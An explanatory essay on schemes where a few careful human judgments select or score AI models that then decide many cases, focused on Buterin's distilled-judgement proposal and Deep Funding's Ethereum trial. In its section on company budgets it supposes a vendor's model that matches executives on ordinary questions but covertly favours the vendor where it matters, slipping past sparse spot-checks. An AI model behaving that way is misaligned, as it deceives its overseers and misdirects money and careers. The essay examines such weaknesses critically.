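# Using AI models to extend a few human spot-checks to large-scale allocation decisions

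## How a few human judgments can decide many cases

Some organisations face more decisions than people can make carefully, such as how to mark tens of thousands of school essays or how to divide a fund among thousands of software projects. One response is to have people judge a small sample and use their judgments to determine which AI model decides the remaining cases, or how. Advocates give the example of a teacher who has 1,000 assignments to grade and time for only 100. Several AI models each grade all 1,000. The teacher compares their grades with her own on the 100 she graded, picks the model that comes closest, and uses its grades for the other 900. The people who built the models do not know which 100 she graded, so they need a model that does well on all 1,000.

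The teacher is the evaluator, the person whose considered judgment the scheme should reproduce. Each of her careful grades is a spot-check, and a model's 1,000 grades are its full list. She has to worry about drift, the gap between the model's grades and the careful grades she would have given. She can see drift directly only on the assignments she has graded herself.

British schools already do something close to this. *AI is uncannily good at judging writing*, by No More Marking, a company that runs school writing assessments, describes a round with about 70,000 pieces of writing from 177 UK secondary schools. The company recommends that AI make 90% of the judgments and teachers 10%, and most of the schools did so. With that split, the company notes, a human still sees every piece twice. The AI matched 83% of the teachers' 133,983 decisions, which the company says is about as often as human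 judges agree with each other. Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment* reports that in an earlier trial with 5,251 pupils, the AI matched 81% of 3,640 human decisions, while human judges had agreed 87% of the time in the company's previous all-human assessment of that year group.

### The common steps

The schemes differ in detail, but most go through some version of these steps:

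1. The organisers define the question, for instance which of two projects has contributed more.
2. They draw a sample of cases, or of pairs of cases.
3. Evaluators judge the sample.
4. The organisers or outside contestants fit models to some of the judgments.
5. The organisers select the models that best match the judgments, or pay people according to the match.
6. The chosen model, or a blend of several, decides every case.
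7. Evaluators judge a fresh sample, to see whether the decisions still match.

Deep Funding, a scheme inspired by Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin, divides money among the open-source projects behind that blockchain. One contest team noted in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that the scheme's human evaluators, called jurors, judged what a project had contributed, whereas a funder who wants the ecosystem to grow should pay at least partly for what a project will contribute next. David Gasquez, who entered both the contest and a later market, complains in *Deep Funding* that the organisers have no process for evaluating the weights, meaning each project's share of the money, once they have set them.

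### Three uses for the judgments

A developer can train a model on the judgments directly. Language model companies do this when they build reward models, which learn from human comparisons to score answers that no person has seen. But the developer can't use the same judgments to measure how well the model does on new cases, so some have to stay out of training as a holdout.

Organisers can also use the judgments to choose among finished models, as the teacher does, which takes far fewer judgments than training one. A hundred grades would be too few to train a grader well from scratch, but they can separate a good grader from a bad one. They are less reliable for estimating how good the winner is. Suppose 50 models enter, each of which would disagree with the teacher on 15% of assignments, and their errors are independent. By luck alone, the one with the best score will typically show only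 about 8 disagreements in her 100 grades. If she takes 8% as the winner's error rate, she will underestimate it by nearly half. To get an unbiased estimate, she needs a second batch of grades that she didn't use to choose the winner.

In *Deep Funding*, Yeung, Lesaege and Mehta propose a market in which traders buy and sell contracts that pay according to jurors' verdict on a project. Some contracts pay only if jurors evaluate the project. The price then serves as a forecast of the verdict, which organisers can use for projects that no juror evaluates. Traders must not know in advance which projects jurors will evaluate; Yeung and colleagues compare them to students who have to study every topic because any of them might be in the exam. The projects must also be chosen at random, because otherwise one can't assume that the verdict expected if jurors evaluate a project is the same as the verdict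 expected in general. Under the proposal, however, jurors are sent to projects whose prices swing widely or show signs of manipulation, or for which somebody has paid for an evaluation, and the two expectations may differ for those projects.

### Why people compare instead of scoring

In many of these schemes, the evaluator makes a pairwise comparison, saying which of two items is better instead of grading each one. This seems to waste effort, because a comparison yields only one bit of information, while someone who scores two essays 70 and 60 shows which is better and also gives each a grade.

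Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that reasoning in seven experiments on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Each experiment randomly assigned 100 people either to give numbers or to say which of two items had the larger number. The researchers then converted the numbers into comparisons and counted the errors. For distances between cities, people got the order wrong 46% of the time when they gave numbers and 17% when they compared directly. For the areas of circles, the figures were 18% and 6%. Advertising taglines have no right order, so the researchers counted disagreements between people instead, and the rates were nearly equal (31% and 29%). Comparing was faster in all seven tasks. Evidently people do not compare two things by first scoring each in their heads.

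Lower noise alone does not make comparisons better than scores, because each comparison also carries less information. Shah and colleagues worked out the worst-case estimation error for both methods and found that it shrinks at the same rate as answers accumulate, so comparisons are more accurate whenever their noise is low enough relative to that of scores. They advise first trying both methods on a few cases with known answers. Cao and Bayati (2024), in *A Probabilistic Approach for Model Alignment with Human Comparisons*, found a similar limit when they predicted the outcomes of crowdfunding campaigns with simulated evaluators. Replacing part of a fixed budget of labels with comparisons improved accuracy when labels were scarce, but stopped helping as labels accumulated.

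When experts are judging, comparisons can have a large advantage over scores. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers assessed AI-written legal work on 30 tasks. The researchers had varied the prompt to produce work at three quality levels. Rankings from the lawyers' comparisons had an average correlation of 0.908 with the intended order, against 0.150 for scores on a checklist of criteria, and the comparisons took less than half the time. The gap is much smaller for individual judgments (66.9% in the intended order, against 54.2%), and it may partly reflect the particular checklists used.

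Comparisons can rank items but can't show how good they are. If a teacher says only which of two essays is better, we can't tell whether all the essays are bad. Zhao, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, had 15 experts both rate and compare Chinese paintings. The experts agreed more closely on the order when they compared paintings than when they rated them (0.795 against 0.697, where 1 means identical rankings), but the researchers needed the ratings to place the paintings on a scale from 1 to 5.

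### From comparisons to scores

The standard tool for turning comparisons into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives every item a latent score u, and the chance that A beats B depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A)))

If A and B have equal scores, A has a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1.1 raises A's chance to 75%, and a lead of 2.2 raises it to 90%. Fitting the model means finding the scores that make the observed verdicts most probable.

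*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) reviews the conditions under which this works. Adding the same constant to every score changes nothing, so the analyst has to fix a zero point. The comparisons must link all the items, directly or through chains. If jurors compare only A with B and C with D, the data can't place A relative to C. An item that wins every comparison gets an infinite score unless the analyst limits scores with a penalty or a prior. No set of scores can represent circular preferences, such as A over B, B over C, and C over A.

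Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) analysed 101 datasets in *Comparative judgement as a research tool* and found that 10 comparisons per item are generally enough. For 1,000 items that means 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons, depending on whether each comparison counts towards both of its items. This is a small part of the 499,500 possible pairs, but still far more than a few spot-checks. The main reduction comes from computing each score from the item itself, for example from its text, instead of estimating a separate number for each item. Fang and colleagues do this for reward models with a single function r, where the difference r(A) − r(B) determines the chance that A wins. Once fitted, r can score items that nobody has compared.

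Bradley–Terry scores measure how reliably one item beats another, which is not the same as how much more it is worth. If every juror thinks A slightly more valuable than B, A wins every time and its score runs far ahead. For dividing money that is a serious defect, so Deep Funding's jurors also give a multiplier: B deserves m times as much as A. The model then has to predict the logarithm of the multiplier,

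s(B) − s(A) ≈ ln m

and the fit minimises the average squared gap between the two sides. The weight of an item is exp(s) for that item divided by the sum of exp(s) over all items, so that the weights sum to 1. One contestant in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* did exactly this with 374 comparisons among 45 projects.

Suppose jurors say that A deserves 4 times as much as B, B deserves twice as much as C, and A deserves twice as much as C. These answers contradict each other, because the first two imply that A deserves 8 times as much as C. The least-squares fit spreads the inconsistency evenly over the three answers and gives A, B and C weights of about 58%, 23% and 18%, so A gets about 2.5 times as much as B and 3.2 times as much as C.

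Real multipliers are more extreme than that. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, an account by the developer of a later jury interface, reports that the median multiplier in Deep Funding's first jury data was 5, while the best joint fit to all the comparisons implied a median ratio of only 1.8. One juror rated the programming language Solidity at 999 times the value of Remix, another project on the list, and after the fit Solidity received roughly 25% of all funding. Squaring the gaps gives such answers a lot of influence on the fit. A later round, described in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*, instead scored contestants' weights for 98 projects by Huber loss, which squares small gaps but grows only linearly for large ones.

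### What a random check can show

Suppose a model has made 1,000 decisions. An evaluator checks a random 100 of them and disagrees with 8. She estimates that the model departs from her judgment in 8% of all cases, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 15%, or about 40 to 150 of the 1,000 decisions. The width of the interval depends on the number of checks and hardly at all on the number of decisions. The same result from 100 checks would give almost the same interval for 100,000 decisions, so she can oversee a very large task with a small sample. She would have to check 400 decisions to halve the width.

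The calculation assumes that the sample was random and that the 100 checks played no part in training or choosing the model. Even then, it gives her only an overall error rate, not which of the 900 unchecked decisions are wrong or whether the errors are concentrated in one group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 assignments come from pupils who are still learning English. About five of those will be in her sample, and a model that misgrades half of them will add two or three errors to her count, too few to reveal the pattern.

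She also cannot tell from a disagreement who was right. No More Marking attributed all of its very large disagreements to human error. In the largest, a teacher had passed over a good essay in poor handwriting, which the AI had transcribed accurately. The company sells AI judging, so it has an interest in blaming human error, but that explanation is plausible for this essay, and the case would still have lowered the AI's agreement rate.

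Drift has four main sources. Evaluators may be noisy or biased. *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025) found that two jurors who compared the same pair of similar projects picked the same winner only 63% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The sample may be unrepresentative, as when evaluators check only familiar cases and the model decides the obscure ones. Builders may optimise for the measure rather than the judgment behind it, which may explain why one Deep Funding entry was in the top ten on the provisional leaderboard but scored nothing on the hidden final test. Finally, projects release new versions and, as Gasquez notes in *Deep Funding*, jurors' preferences shift, while a model fitted to last year's judgments does not change.

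## Buterin's proposal: a jury checks a sample and competing AIs fill in the rest

Deep Funding puts into practice an idea from Vitalik Buterin's February 2025 essay *AI as the engine, humans as the steering wheel*. Buterin values democratic institutions because no single person can redirect them on a whim. But each voter has little influence and therefore little reason to think hard about any one of the thousands of questions an institution may face. He proposes that people answer a few questions very carefully and that AIs compete to answer the rest as those people would. He calls this distilled human judgement.

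He had described its main ingredient three months earlier, in *From prediction markets to info finance* (2024). A community may trust a human procedure, such as an expert panel, but find it too slow and expensive to use for every decision. Buterin, who credits the economist Robin Hanson with the idea, suggests opening a small betting market on what the panel would decide. The panel itself decides only 0.01% of cases, and in those the organisers pay the bettors according to its verdict. Only people who predict the panel well make money, so the market's forecasts should come to resemble the panel's decisions. The word "distilled" comes from machine learning, where developers train a small model to imitate a large one.

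"Info finance" is Buterin's broader name for designing markets to answer a chosen question. Marginal Revolution's *Info Finance* (2024) quotes him as saying that the designer should "start from a fact that you want to know". Markets on minor questions often work badly because it isn't worth a skilled trader's time to study one in detail for a profit of a few hundred dollars. AIs can do this work much more cheaply, and Buterin expects them to produce reasonably good forecasts even where people bet only $10 in total. In the 2024 essay, distilled human judgement meant a betting market of this kind, but the 2025 proposal replaces the betting with a contest.

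### Why not put one AI in charge?

It would be simpler to write the group's wishes into a single model's instructions and let it control the money. Buterin expects many groups to do this and thinks it will often work well enough. He objects to it for institutions that are meant to last, because these need what he calls credible neutrality: people should be able to see from the rules alone that the institution favours nobody in particular. In *Credible Neutrality As A Guiding Principle* (2020), which he wrote for the website Nakamoto, he gives four rules for achieving it:

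1. Don't write specific people or outcomes into the mechanism. Paying anyone who mines a block is neutral, while paying Bob 1,000 coins because he has written a lot of code is not.
2. Publish the rules and let anyone verify that the organisers followed them.
3. Keep it simple. Someone who can adjust fifty parameters can probably find a setting that favours their friends, which is much harder with one or two.
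4. Don't change it too often. Each change gives the designers a new chance to favour people whose circumstances they now know.

Buterin thinks a language model fails all four. Training gives it preferences about particular people and outcomes. Nobody can tell from its parameters how it will decide, even if its developer publishes them all. It is extremely complex, and its owners will want to replace it every few months. He would rather have a short set of rules that stays the same while the models change. Any AI may compete under those rules, much as simple property laws let traders supply the intelligence in a market.

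This moves the problem of neutrality to the choice of jurors and rules without fully solving it. Deep Funding's rules don't name any project as a winner, but everything else depends on what the jurors think. Deep Funding's *Scaling High Quality Human Judgement* says the organisers pick them by "nomination, invitation or application". The organisers have also changed the rules between rounds, from squared gaps to Huber loss and then to a market. Gasquez reports in *Deep Funding* that the choice of formula has a very large effect on what projects receive, and he wants a clearer process for deciding who chooses it. In the pilot, the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals got 30% of the weight, which jurors did not think reasonable.

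Competition also protects only against biases that the contestants don't share. If they all build on the same few language models, and those models overrate projects with good documentation, every combination of their answers will overrate them too. The jury might expose the bias, but there would be no better list to switch to. An open contest at least lets an outsider who notices the bias profit from correcting it.

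In the 2020 essay, Buterin accepts imperfectly neutral mechanisms where nobody has yet found a neutral one that works. By that standard, a group that attracts few contestants could reasonably use one AI and test it against the same spot-checks.

### Scoring a full list

Suppose there are a million questions about who deserves credit for what. The jury answers perhaps 100 of them. Anyone may submit answers to all of them, produced by an AI, by hand or by both, and the organisers compare these with the jury's answers.

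If a juror says that B deserves m times as much credit as A, and a list x gives them x(B) and x(A), the penalty is

(ln x(B) − ln x(A) − ln m)²

and the list's score is the sum of these penalties, so lower is better. Say the list implies that B deserves 2 times as much as A, and the juror says 5 times. The penalty is (ln 5 − ln 2)², or about 0.84. A list that implied 12.5 to 1 would pay the same, because it is too high by the same factor of 2.5.

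The function has some consequences that a contestant would want to know:

- It gives no special credit for picking the right winner. Against the juror's 5 to 1, a list that implies 50 to 1 and a list that gives A twice as much as B are both wrong by a factor of 10, and both pay about 5.3.
- When jurors disagree, the best answer is the geometric mean of their multipliers. If one says 2 and another says 8, a list does best by implying 4.
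- A list that gives a project nothing gets an infinite penalty if a juror compares that project with one that has a positive weight, so it's safest to give every project something.
- The amount of money makes no difference. Reversing the shares of two projects due $5 and $10 costs as much as reversing those of two projects due $5,000 and $10,000.

Because of that last property, a list can score well and still misdirect a lot of money. Funders who care about the total misallocated would need to give more weight to comparisons between large recipients, or have the jury check more of those comparisons.

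### Combining the lists, and the problem of copies

Buterin doesn't want to use only the single best list. He suggests finding the combination of lists that fits the jury best,

c₁ × list 1 + c₂ × list 2 + … + cₙ × list n

where no coefficient c is negative and they all sum to 1. The same coefficients split the reward, so a contestant whose list has a coefficient of 0.3 gets 30% of the prize money. This lets several contestants earn something, which makes it harder for one to monopolise the contest. Buterin also wants to stop people from earning more by submitting the same answers repeatedly. If the organisers simply gave equal prizes to the top ten lists, the person with the best list could submit it ten times and take everything.

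Under this rule, a contestant earns nothing extra by submitting an exact copy of their own list. The copy makes no new combination possible, so the two lists share the coefficient that the original would have had alone. But if somebody else submits the copy, the original contestant may lose some or all of the reward, because every way of splitting the coefficient fits the jury's judgments equally well. The organisers therefore have to keep lists secret until the deadline.

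Competitors can raise their share of the prize by submitting altered copies of their own lists. Suppose the jury answers two questions. Ann matches it on question 1 and misses by 1 on question 2, measured as a difference in logarithms. Ben misses by 1 on question 1 and matches on question 2. If we assume that combining two lists averages their errors, the best combination is half and half, and each gets half of the prize. Now suppose Ann submits two versions of her list, one with her answer to question 2 raised by 0.5 and one with it lowered by 0.5. One version misses by 1.5 on that question and the other by 0.5. The best combination is now 80% Ann's better version and 20% Ben's list, so Ann's share rises from 50% to 80%, though she knows no more about the projects.

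In a real contest Ann would not know which questions the jury had answered, so she would have to vary her whole list at random, and most variations would make it worse. But she could submit many lists. If 200 lists have independent random errors on 100 jury answers, and each pattern of errors is as likely as its exact opposite, then by Wendel's theorem, a result in geometry, there is an even chance that some combination of the lists matches all 100 answers exactly. That combination could still be useless for the other 999,900 questions.

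Buterin's rule prevents people from profiting by repeating a guess, but they can still profit by submitting many slightly different guesses. The organisers could limit each person to a few lists, though they would then have to check identities. They could also set the coefficients using half of the jury's answers and pay contestants according to how much their lists help on the other half, where a variation that matched the first half by luck would probably not help.

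### Credit that flows through a graph

Most open-source software relies on other software, whose developers may be almost unknown to users. In the info finance essay, Buterin complains that public funding for such work tends to become a popularity contest that people without the time or talent for self-promotion lose. He would instead trace credit backwards through a dependency graph, a map of which projects build on which others. The weight on each link is the share of credit that one project passes to another.

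His example concerns ideas instead of software. In a simulated round on the philosophical origins of Ethereum, the cypherpunk movement, which promoted cryptography as a defence of privacy, gets 20.5% of the credit. It keeps 40% of that for its own original contribution and passes 60% to its influences, and libertarian minarchism and anarchism receive 17.3% of the amount passed on. The same libertarian ideas also influenced Bitcoin's monetary philosophy, which gets 19.5% of the credit for Ethereum, passes on 64.8%, and gives them 20.1% of that. To find their total share, one multiplies the weights along each path and adds the results:

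0.205 × 0.6 × 0.173 + 0.195 × 0.648 × 0.201 ≈ 0.0213 + 0.0254 = 0.0467

Buterin gives the total as 0.0466. Either way, the libertarians would receive a little under $5 of a $100 donation.

Contestants in the software contest had to assign the same kinds of weights at three levels. According to Deep Funding, they divided credit for Ethereum among 34 main projects, decided how much of its credit each project should keep, and divided the rest among more than 5,000 dependencies. The complete graph was to have about 15,000 weights.

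Errors multiply along a path. If three successive weights are each 25% too high, the project at the end gets 95% too much. An error near the top also affects every project below it, and a simple random sample would probably miss it, because 100 checks drawn from 15,000 weights have about an 80% chance of including none of the 34 at the top. Organisers have to sample each level separately to learn how well the models do at the top, where most of the money is divided.

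The models assign weights within a graph of code dependencies, but the graph itself can be wrong. Gitcoin's *Deep Funding (AI-PGF)* (2026) points out that such a graph leaves out teaching, documentation and community work, and that developers could add unnecessary dependencies to attract money. A juror comparing two listed projects will not discover that a third should have been included. The weights could therefore agree perfectly with the jury on every listed project and still produce an allocation that the jurors would reject if they saw what was missing.

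### Work made to impress AIs

Once AIs decide who gets paid, contributors have a reason to produce work that AIs will rate highly. Buterin worries about people generating large amounts of code that looks impressive but does nothing useful. He thinks jurors would notice, but a model built before this became common might not.

Random spot-checks do little to deter this. If the jury answers 100 questions out of a million, each question has a 1 in 10,000 chance of selection. If a fake contribution appears in 50 questions, there is only about a 0.5% chance that the jury will check any of them. The model's builder therefore loses almost nothing if the model credits the fake, and the faker will probably get paid.

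Buterin suggests a challenge mechanism. Anyone may flag a contribution they think is gaming the models, and the jury must then judge it. The challenger gets a reward if the jury agrees and pays a penalty if it doesn't. If the reward is $100 and the penalty is $300, a challenge is worth making only if the challenger is more than 75% sure of winning. The jury's answer also counts in scoring the lists, which gives builders a reason to look for fakes themselves. Ideally, the threat of a challenge would deter gaming, so challenges would be rare.

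However, somebody has to notice the fake and think it worth challenging. A rival project will look closely at a large recipient, but perhaps nobody will examine hundreds of accounts that each collect $20. Jurors can also be fooled, especially by code in a field they don't know. And because challenged cases are chosen for being unusual, organisers can't simply add them to the random sample when they estimate a model's overall error. A model that does badly on 30 challenged contributions may still do well on ordinary ones. In Deep Funding's later market, jurors also examine suspicious cases, and Yeung and colleagues explain that the jury's verdict can replace the market's price when the organisers divide the money.

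### Is checking credit like checking a sudoku?

Buterin proposes that AIs find answers and people verify them. He justifies this division of labour by analogy with a sudoku, which is hard to solve but easy to check.

Credit has no fixed rules for checking an answer, as a sudoku does. Anyone who carefully checks that each row, column and box of a sudoku contains every digit from 1 to 9 will reach the same conclusion, and a grid that passes is correct in full. Jurors often disagree about similar projects, and *deepfunding jury analysis* found that even for dissimilar ones they picked the same winner only 89% of the time. A list of credit shares that matches 100 jury answers may also still be wrong about any comparison the jury didn't judge.

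The analogy is also wrong about why the scheme saves human work. The scheme saves work because jurors answer only a few questions, as in an audit. Each question is no easier for a juror than for the AI, whereas checking a completed sudoku is much easier than solving one. The juror has to work out for herself how much A and B contributed, and the organisers then compare her answer with the AI's.

Some other mechanisms for collective decisions assume an independent check. The one that Braz, Correia and Poças (2026) design for expert councils governing blockchain organisations assumes a tool that reports afterwards whether the chosen option succeeded. But no later event will show that a software library deserved 3% of the credit for Ethereum. In *Weight Allocation Mechanism Evals*, Gasquez (2025) accepts that there is no objective truth here and that it is hard even to say what a "better" allocation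 would be. He suggests measuring how closely each set of weights agrees with jurors' comparisons, and always including a simple baseline, such as weights that an expert writes down in ten minutes.

I think the best defence of Buterin is that he doesn't need an objective truth about credit.

Under his proposal, the AIs are supposed to reproduce the verdicts of a jury that the community regards as legitimate. Courts rely on a similar kind of legitimacy, since people accept a verdict partly because they accept how the court reached it. Organisers can test a model by comparing its answers with the jury's, even if the question of who deserves the credit has no correct answer. Where jurors disagree, the target is their typical answer, which organisers can estimate more precisely by adding jurors.

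This makes the scheme depend on the jury's legitimacy. *The Legitimacy Engine*, an essay by a Deep Funding participant, argues that nomination and invitation favour insiders, and that the experts who agree to serve may not be representative of everyone invited. A model that matched such a jury perfectly would have zero drift, but it would spread the jury's biases over the entire graph and outsiders would still have grounds for complaint.

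The models' predictions may also lack the jury's legitimacy. If a project loses because a combination of models predicted what a jury would have said, nobody has considered its case, as a jury would have, and there may be nobody who can explain the result. *The Legitimacy Engine* describes how responsibility gets lost when the developer can blame the data, the people who supplied the data can blame their guidelines, and the user can blame the model. It recommends that AIs gather evidence and flag suspicious patterns, while a randomly selected assembly of 30 to 50 people sets the priorities. That would give people more control over the priorities, but they would still need a way to apply them to thousands of projects. For the smallest decisions, even this essay relies on AI agents with periodic human spot-checks.

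### Company budgets and promotions

Devansh Mehta, who leads the Ethereum Foundation's work on AI and public goods, would extend the scheme to companies. He fears that each company will end up with one AI, trained on its executives' data, which employees must satisfy to get promotions or attention for their projects. He would prefer a marketplace in which any team or outside contributor can submit a model. The models would all answer the questions executives face, such as how to divide the budget among departments and whom to promote or lay off. Executives would answer some of these questions themselves, see which models came closest to their decisions, and use those models for the rest. Mehta compares this to buying vegetables, where a customer who dislikes one seller's prices can go to another.

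But the customer in this market is the executive, so an employee whom the winning model passes over can't switch to another. If executives tend to promote people who resemble them, a model that favours the same people will win the contest and apply that preference to everyone. The defence that the AI follows a legitimate jury's judgments is also weaker here, because the employees had no part in choosing the jury.

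Executives usually decide the largest and most contentious cases themselves, so how well a model matches their decisions is a poor guide to how it will handle routine cases. They may also decide too few cases to reliably tell which model is better. Suppose they decide 20 promotions, and one model would agree with them 80% of the time in the long run and another 70%. If the models' errors are independent, the worse model will tie with or beat the better one nearly 30% of the time.

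Mehta links his proposal to the AI researcher Paul Christiano's definition of alignment, under which an AI is aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants. Only models that accurately predict the operator's decisions would get power, but accurate prediction doesn't show what a model is trying to do. A vendor could submit a model that copies the executives' decisions on ordinary budget questions but favours the vendor's own products on the few questions that matter to the vendor. A small sample would probably not catch this.

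Outside contestants would also need personnel files and internal messages to make good predictions. Buterin suggests using cryptography or secure hardware so that models can read private data while releasing only their lists. This would protect the files, but it would exclude human contestants, who can't be allowed to see them, and make it harder for an employee to learn why a model decided against her. The EU's AI Act classes systems that decide promotions and dismissals as high-risk, and *The Legitimacy Engine* cites Article 86 of the Act, which gives people a right to an explanation of certain individual decisions. Telling an employee that the model agreed with executives in other cases would not explain its decision in hers.

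## The 2025 trial: jurors compare Ethereum software projects

Deep Funding's first trial applied Buterin's proposal to the software behind Ethereum. Pairwise, whose voting tool the jurors used, announced a contest covering 40,000 open-source dependencies, with results due in late February 2025. Gitcoin's *deep funding visual guide* gives the planned budget: $170,000 for software projects, divided according to the winning models' weights; $40,000 for the models that best matched the jury; and $40,000 for interesting open-source models.

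The contest the organisers finally judged was much smaller. They cut the map to 5,024 dependencies of 31 main projects, according to Deep Funding's *Dependency Graph*, and then asked for weights for only 45 repositories, the online folders where projects keep their code. All 45 belonged to three groups of Ethereum developers. The deadline moved from February to May, then to June and finally October. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, the thread where contestants described their methods, the team Omniacs complained that the data, objectives, jurors and scoring functions had changed too.

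Deep Funding reports that over 12,000 participants competed for $30,000 in prizes. The organisers' later account, *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, counts 30 entries. The larger number presumably includes everyone who signed up.

The trial produced useful evidence about how jurors behave, but because the list had been cut to 45 repositories, it showed very little about whether AI can extend their judgments to unfamiliar projects. In a graph of 5,000 dependencies, a model has to judge software that no juror has considered. But 45 repositories form only 990 pairs, and the training data alone contained verdicts on 321 pairs, a few of which involved repositories outside the final list.

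### Five totals for one jury

Published accounts give different numbers of comparisons, mostly because they count different things:

| Comparisons | What the number covers |
|---|---|
| 407 | The contest's training and public validation data, from 37 jurors |
| 611 | Votes from 24 December 2024 to 31 March 2025: 402 on core projects and 209 on dependencies |
| 628 | The public file from the trial, including the hidden test data |
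| About 650 | The total from 45 jurors over roughly nine months |
| 700 | The organisers' later round figure, which seems to include unpublished comparisons |

A reader asked the organisers why they wrote 700 comparisons when the contest data held 407. One organiser replied that the 407 left out the comparisons that decided the final ranking, that the public file held 628, and that they had more in reserve. The hidden test set should therefore contain 221 comparisons, about a third of the public file. The 611 overlap only partly with this file, because it has no votes on dependencies.

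The organisers' rules said that they would divide each juror's answers between training and testing in fixed proportions, but one team reported in *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding* that one juror had 8 answers in training and 2 in the test, while another's were split about evenly. The team also found that projects with higher win rates appeared in more comparisons, although the software was supposed to choose pairs at random. Both irregularities may be accidental, but with so little data, either could change the ranking of contestants.

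### Did the winning weights pay anyone?

The organisers contradict themselves about whether the trial distributed money to projects. They write in their account of the trial that they used the winning model's predictions to divide funds among the repositories through Drips, a payment service. Elsewhere in the same document, they describe the next round as the first time anyone has used Deep Funding to distribute money. Neither passage gives an amount or names a recipient. Deep Funding's project record lists the $30,000 in prizes for contestants but no payments to projects, and one contestant was still asking in the thread whether the winners' weights would determine the allocation.

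The organisers may have paid out a smaller sum, or they may regard the trial as a rehearsal that doesn't count. This evidence doesn't show that projects received the $170,000, and the shares of "funding" that people quote from the trial may only be calculated weights.

### How often jurors agreed

*deepfunding jury analysis*, published in August 2025, examines the 611 early votes. Its author, the blogger Kronosapiens, had volunteered to help design the voting process. For each vote, a juror saw two projects, chose one, gave a multiplier from 1 to 1,024 and could explain the choice. Thirty jurors voted on 35 core projects, and 21 voted on 144 of those projects' dependencies.

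Exactly two jurors had voted on each of 60 pairs of core projects. They chose the same winner in 38 of these pairs (63%, with a 95% interval of about 51% to 74%). If jurors had chosen at random, they would have agreed on half the pairs on average, and on 38 or more about 3% of the time. So they probably agreed more often than chance, though the data only barely rule out chance agreement. Other counts from the trial are similar. *Lessons from Building Verdict*, by Allan Niemerg, who later rebuilt the jury's software, reports 40% disagreement. David Gasquez found that jurors were unanimous on 58% of the training-data pairs that more than one juror had judged.

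Disagreement among jurors limits how well any model can predict their verdicts. If two jurors agree 63% of the time, a model that always picked the likelier winner could match at most about 76% of individual verdicts. A contestant who reaches 70% may therefore be close to the maximum, and one who scores well above 76% on a public leaderboard has probably fitted the noise.

Jurors agreed much more about dependencies, choosing the same winner in 25 of 28 pairs, or 89% (interval 73% to 96%). Kronosapiens calls this striking and thinks larger deployments can now go ahead. But Niemerg says the dependency comparisons largely failed because the lists mixed essential libraries with test tools and formatting packages, so jurors had to answer absurd questions. Two people will easily agree that a cryptographic library matters more than a code formatter, but this doesn't help anyone divide money among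 the libraries. The 209 votes also come to only about three comparisons per dependency, fewer than the ten that Kinnear and colleagues recommend.

### Did longer thought help?

While designing the trial, the organisers argued about whether a juror should spend five seconds or ten minutes on a pair. The median time was 2.8 minutes for core projects and 1.3 minutes for dependencies. Kronosapiens found no correlation between time and multiplier for core projects and a weak positive one for dependencies. He also found that when two jurors judged the same pair of core projects, the slower juror's answer rarely differed much from the faster one's, and when it did, the difference looked random. He concludes that organisers should encourage more and faster decisions.

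The data don't support that much. He measured thinking time as the gap between one vote and the next, which includes typing and interruptions. Jurors may also take longer over hard pairs, which would hide any benefit from the extra time. With no right answers to compare against, he could check only whether slower jurors answered differently, not whether they answered better or worse. For dependencies, the slower juror usually gave a smaller multiplier. Large multipliers were a problem in this trial, so the slower answers may even have been better. Organisers could settle this easily by randomly assigning jurors a time limit and measuring how well the jurors in each group agree.

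### Why the multipliers were too large

The jurors' median multiplier was 5, but the best joint fit implied 1.8. Niemerg infers that the jurors exaggerated differences roughly threefold, partly because nobody had shown them what a reasonable multiplier looks like.

Disagreement about the winner could produce most of this gap without any exaggeration. Suppose every juror who compares A with B gives a multiplier of 5, but 72% favour A and 28% favour B. Two jurors will then disagree 40% of the time, as they did in the trial. A least-squares fit averages the logarithms of their answers, and the opposing answers partly cancel:

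0.72 × ln 5 − 0.28 × ln 5 ≈ 0.71

which is a ratio of about 2 to 1. Each juror may sincerely believe in a fivefold difference, and the fit will still report a twofold one.

Some separate evidence suggests that jurors handle multipliers badly. In *Model Submissions for Ethereum Deep Funding*, Gasquez reports that no juror in the training data gave circular preferences, but some of their multipliers contradicted each other. So jurors probably exaggerate to some extent. But if disagreement is the larger cause, persuading everyone to give smaller numbers would make the data look more consistent without making the jurors agree any more.

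### What one answer of 999 can do

One juror rated Solidity, a programming language, at 999 times the value of Remix, a tool for writing programs in it. The juror could not see that the fit would give Solidity roughly 25% of the funding, and may not have wanted that.

A simplified calculation shows how much one such answer can matter. Suppose a project appears in 17 comparisons, about the average in the training data, and its current score fits 16 of them exactly. In the last comparison, the scores imply a ratio of 2, but the juror says 999. The gap is ln(999/2), or about 6.2. With the other projects' scores held fixed, minimizing squared loss spreads this gap over all 17 comparisons. The project's score rises by 6.2/17 ≈ 0.37, which multiplies its weight relative to every other project by 1.44. A project that had 19% of the fund would now have about 25%.

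Huber loss limits this effect. For a gap r and a threshold δ, the penalty is

½r² if |r| ≤ δ, and δ(|r| − ½δ) if |r| > δ

An answer far past the threshold therefore changes the score no more than one at the threshold. With δ = 1, the 999 raises the project's score by only 1/16 and its share from 19% to about 20%.

Gasquez measured a similar effect in the real data by removing one juror at a time and recomputing the weights. Removing one juror's 17 comparisons, 4.2% of the training data, changed the weights by 34% on average. Removing the next most influential juror's 23 comparisons changed them by about 5%. Of the 321 pairs, 252 were judged by only one juror each, so they had no second answer to offset an extreme one.

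Huber loss can still give a favourite too large a share, because it limits the influence of anyone far from the majority, including people who would have lowered that share. According to Gasquez's notes in *Deep Funding*, Huber loss gave the repository of Ethereum's improvement proposals the 30% that jurors found unreasonable. Suppose, for example, that two jurors say A deserves 10 times as much as B, and a third says B deserves 10 times as much as A. Squared loss gives A a lead of about 2.2 to 1. Huber loss with δ = 1 gives it 6.1 to 1, because it largely discounts the dissenter.

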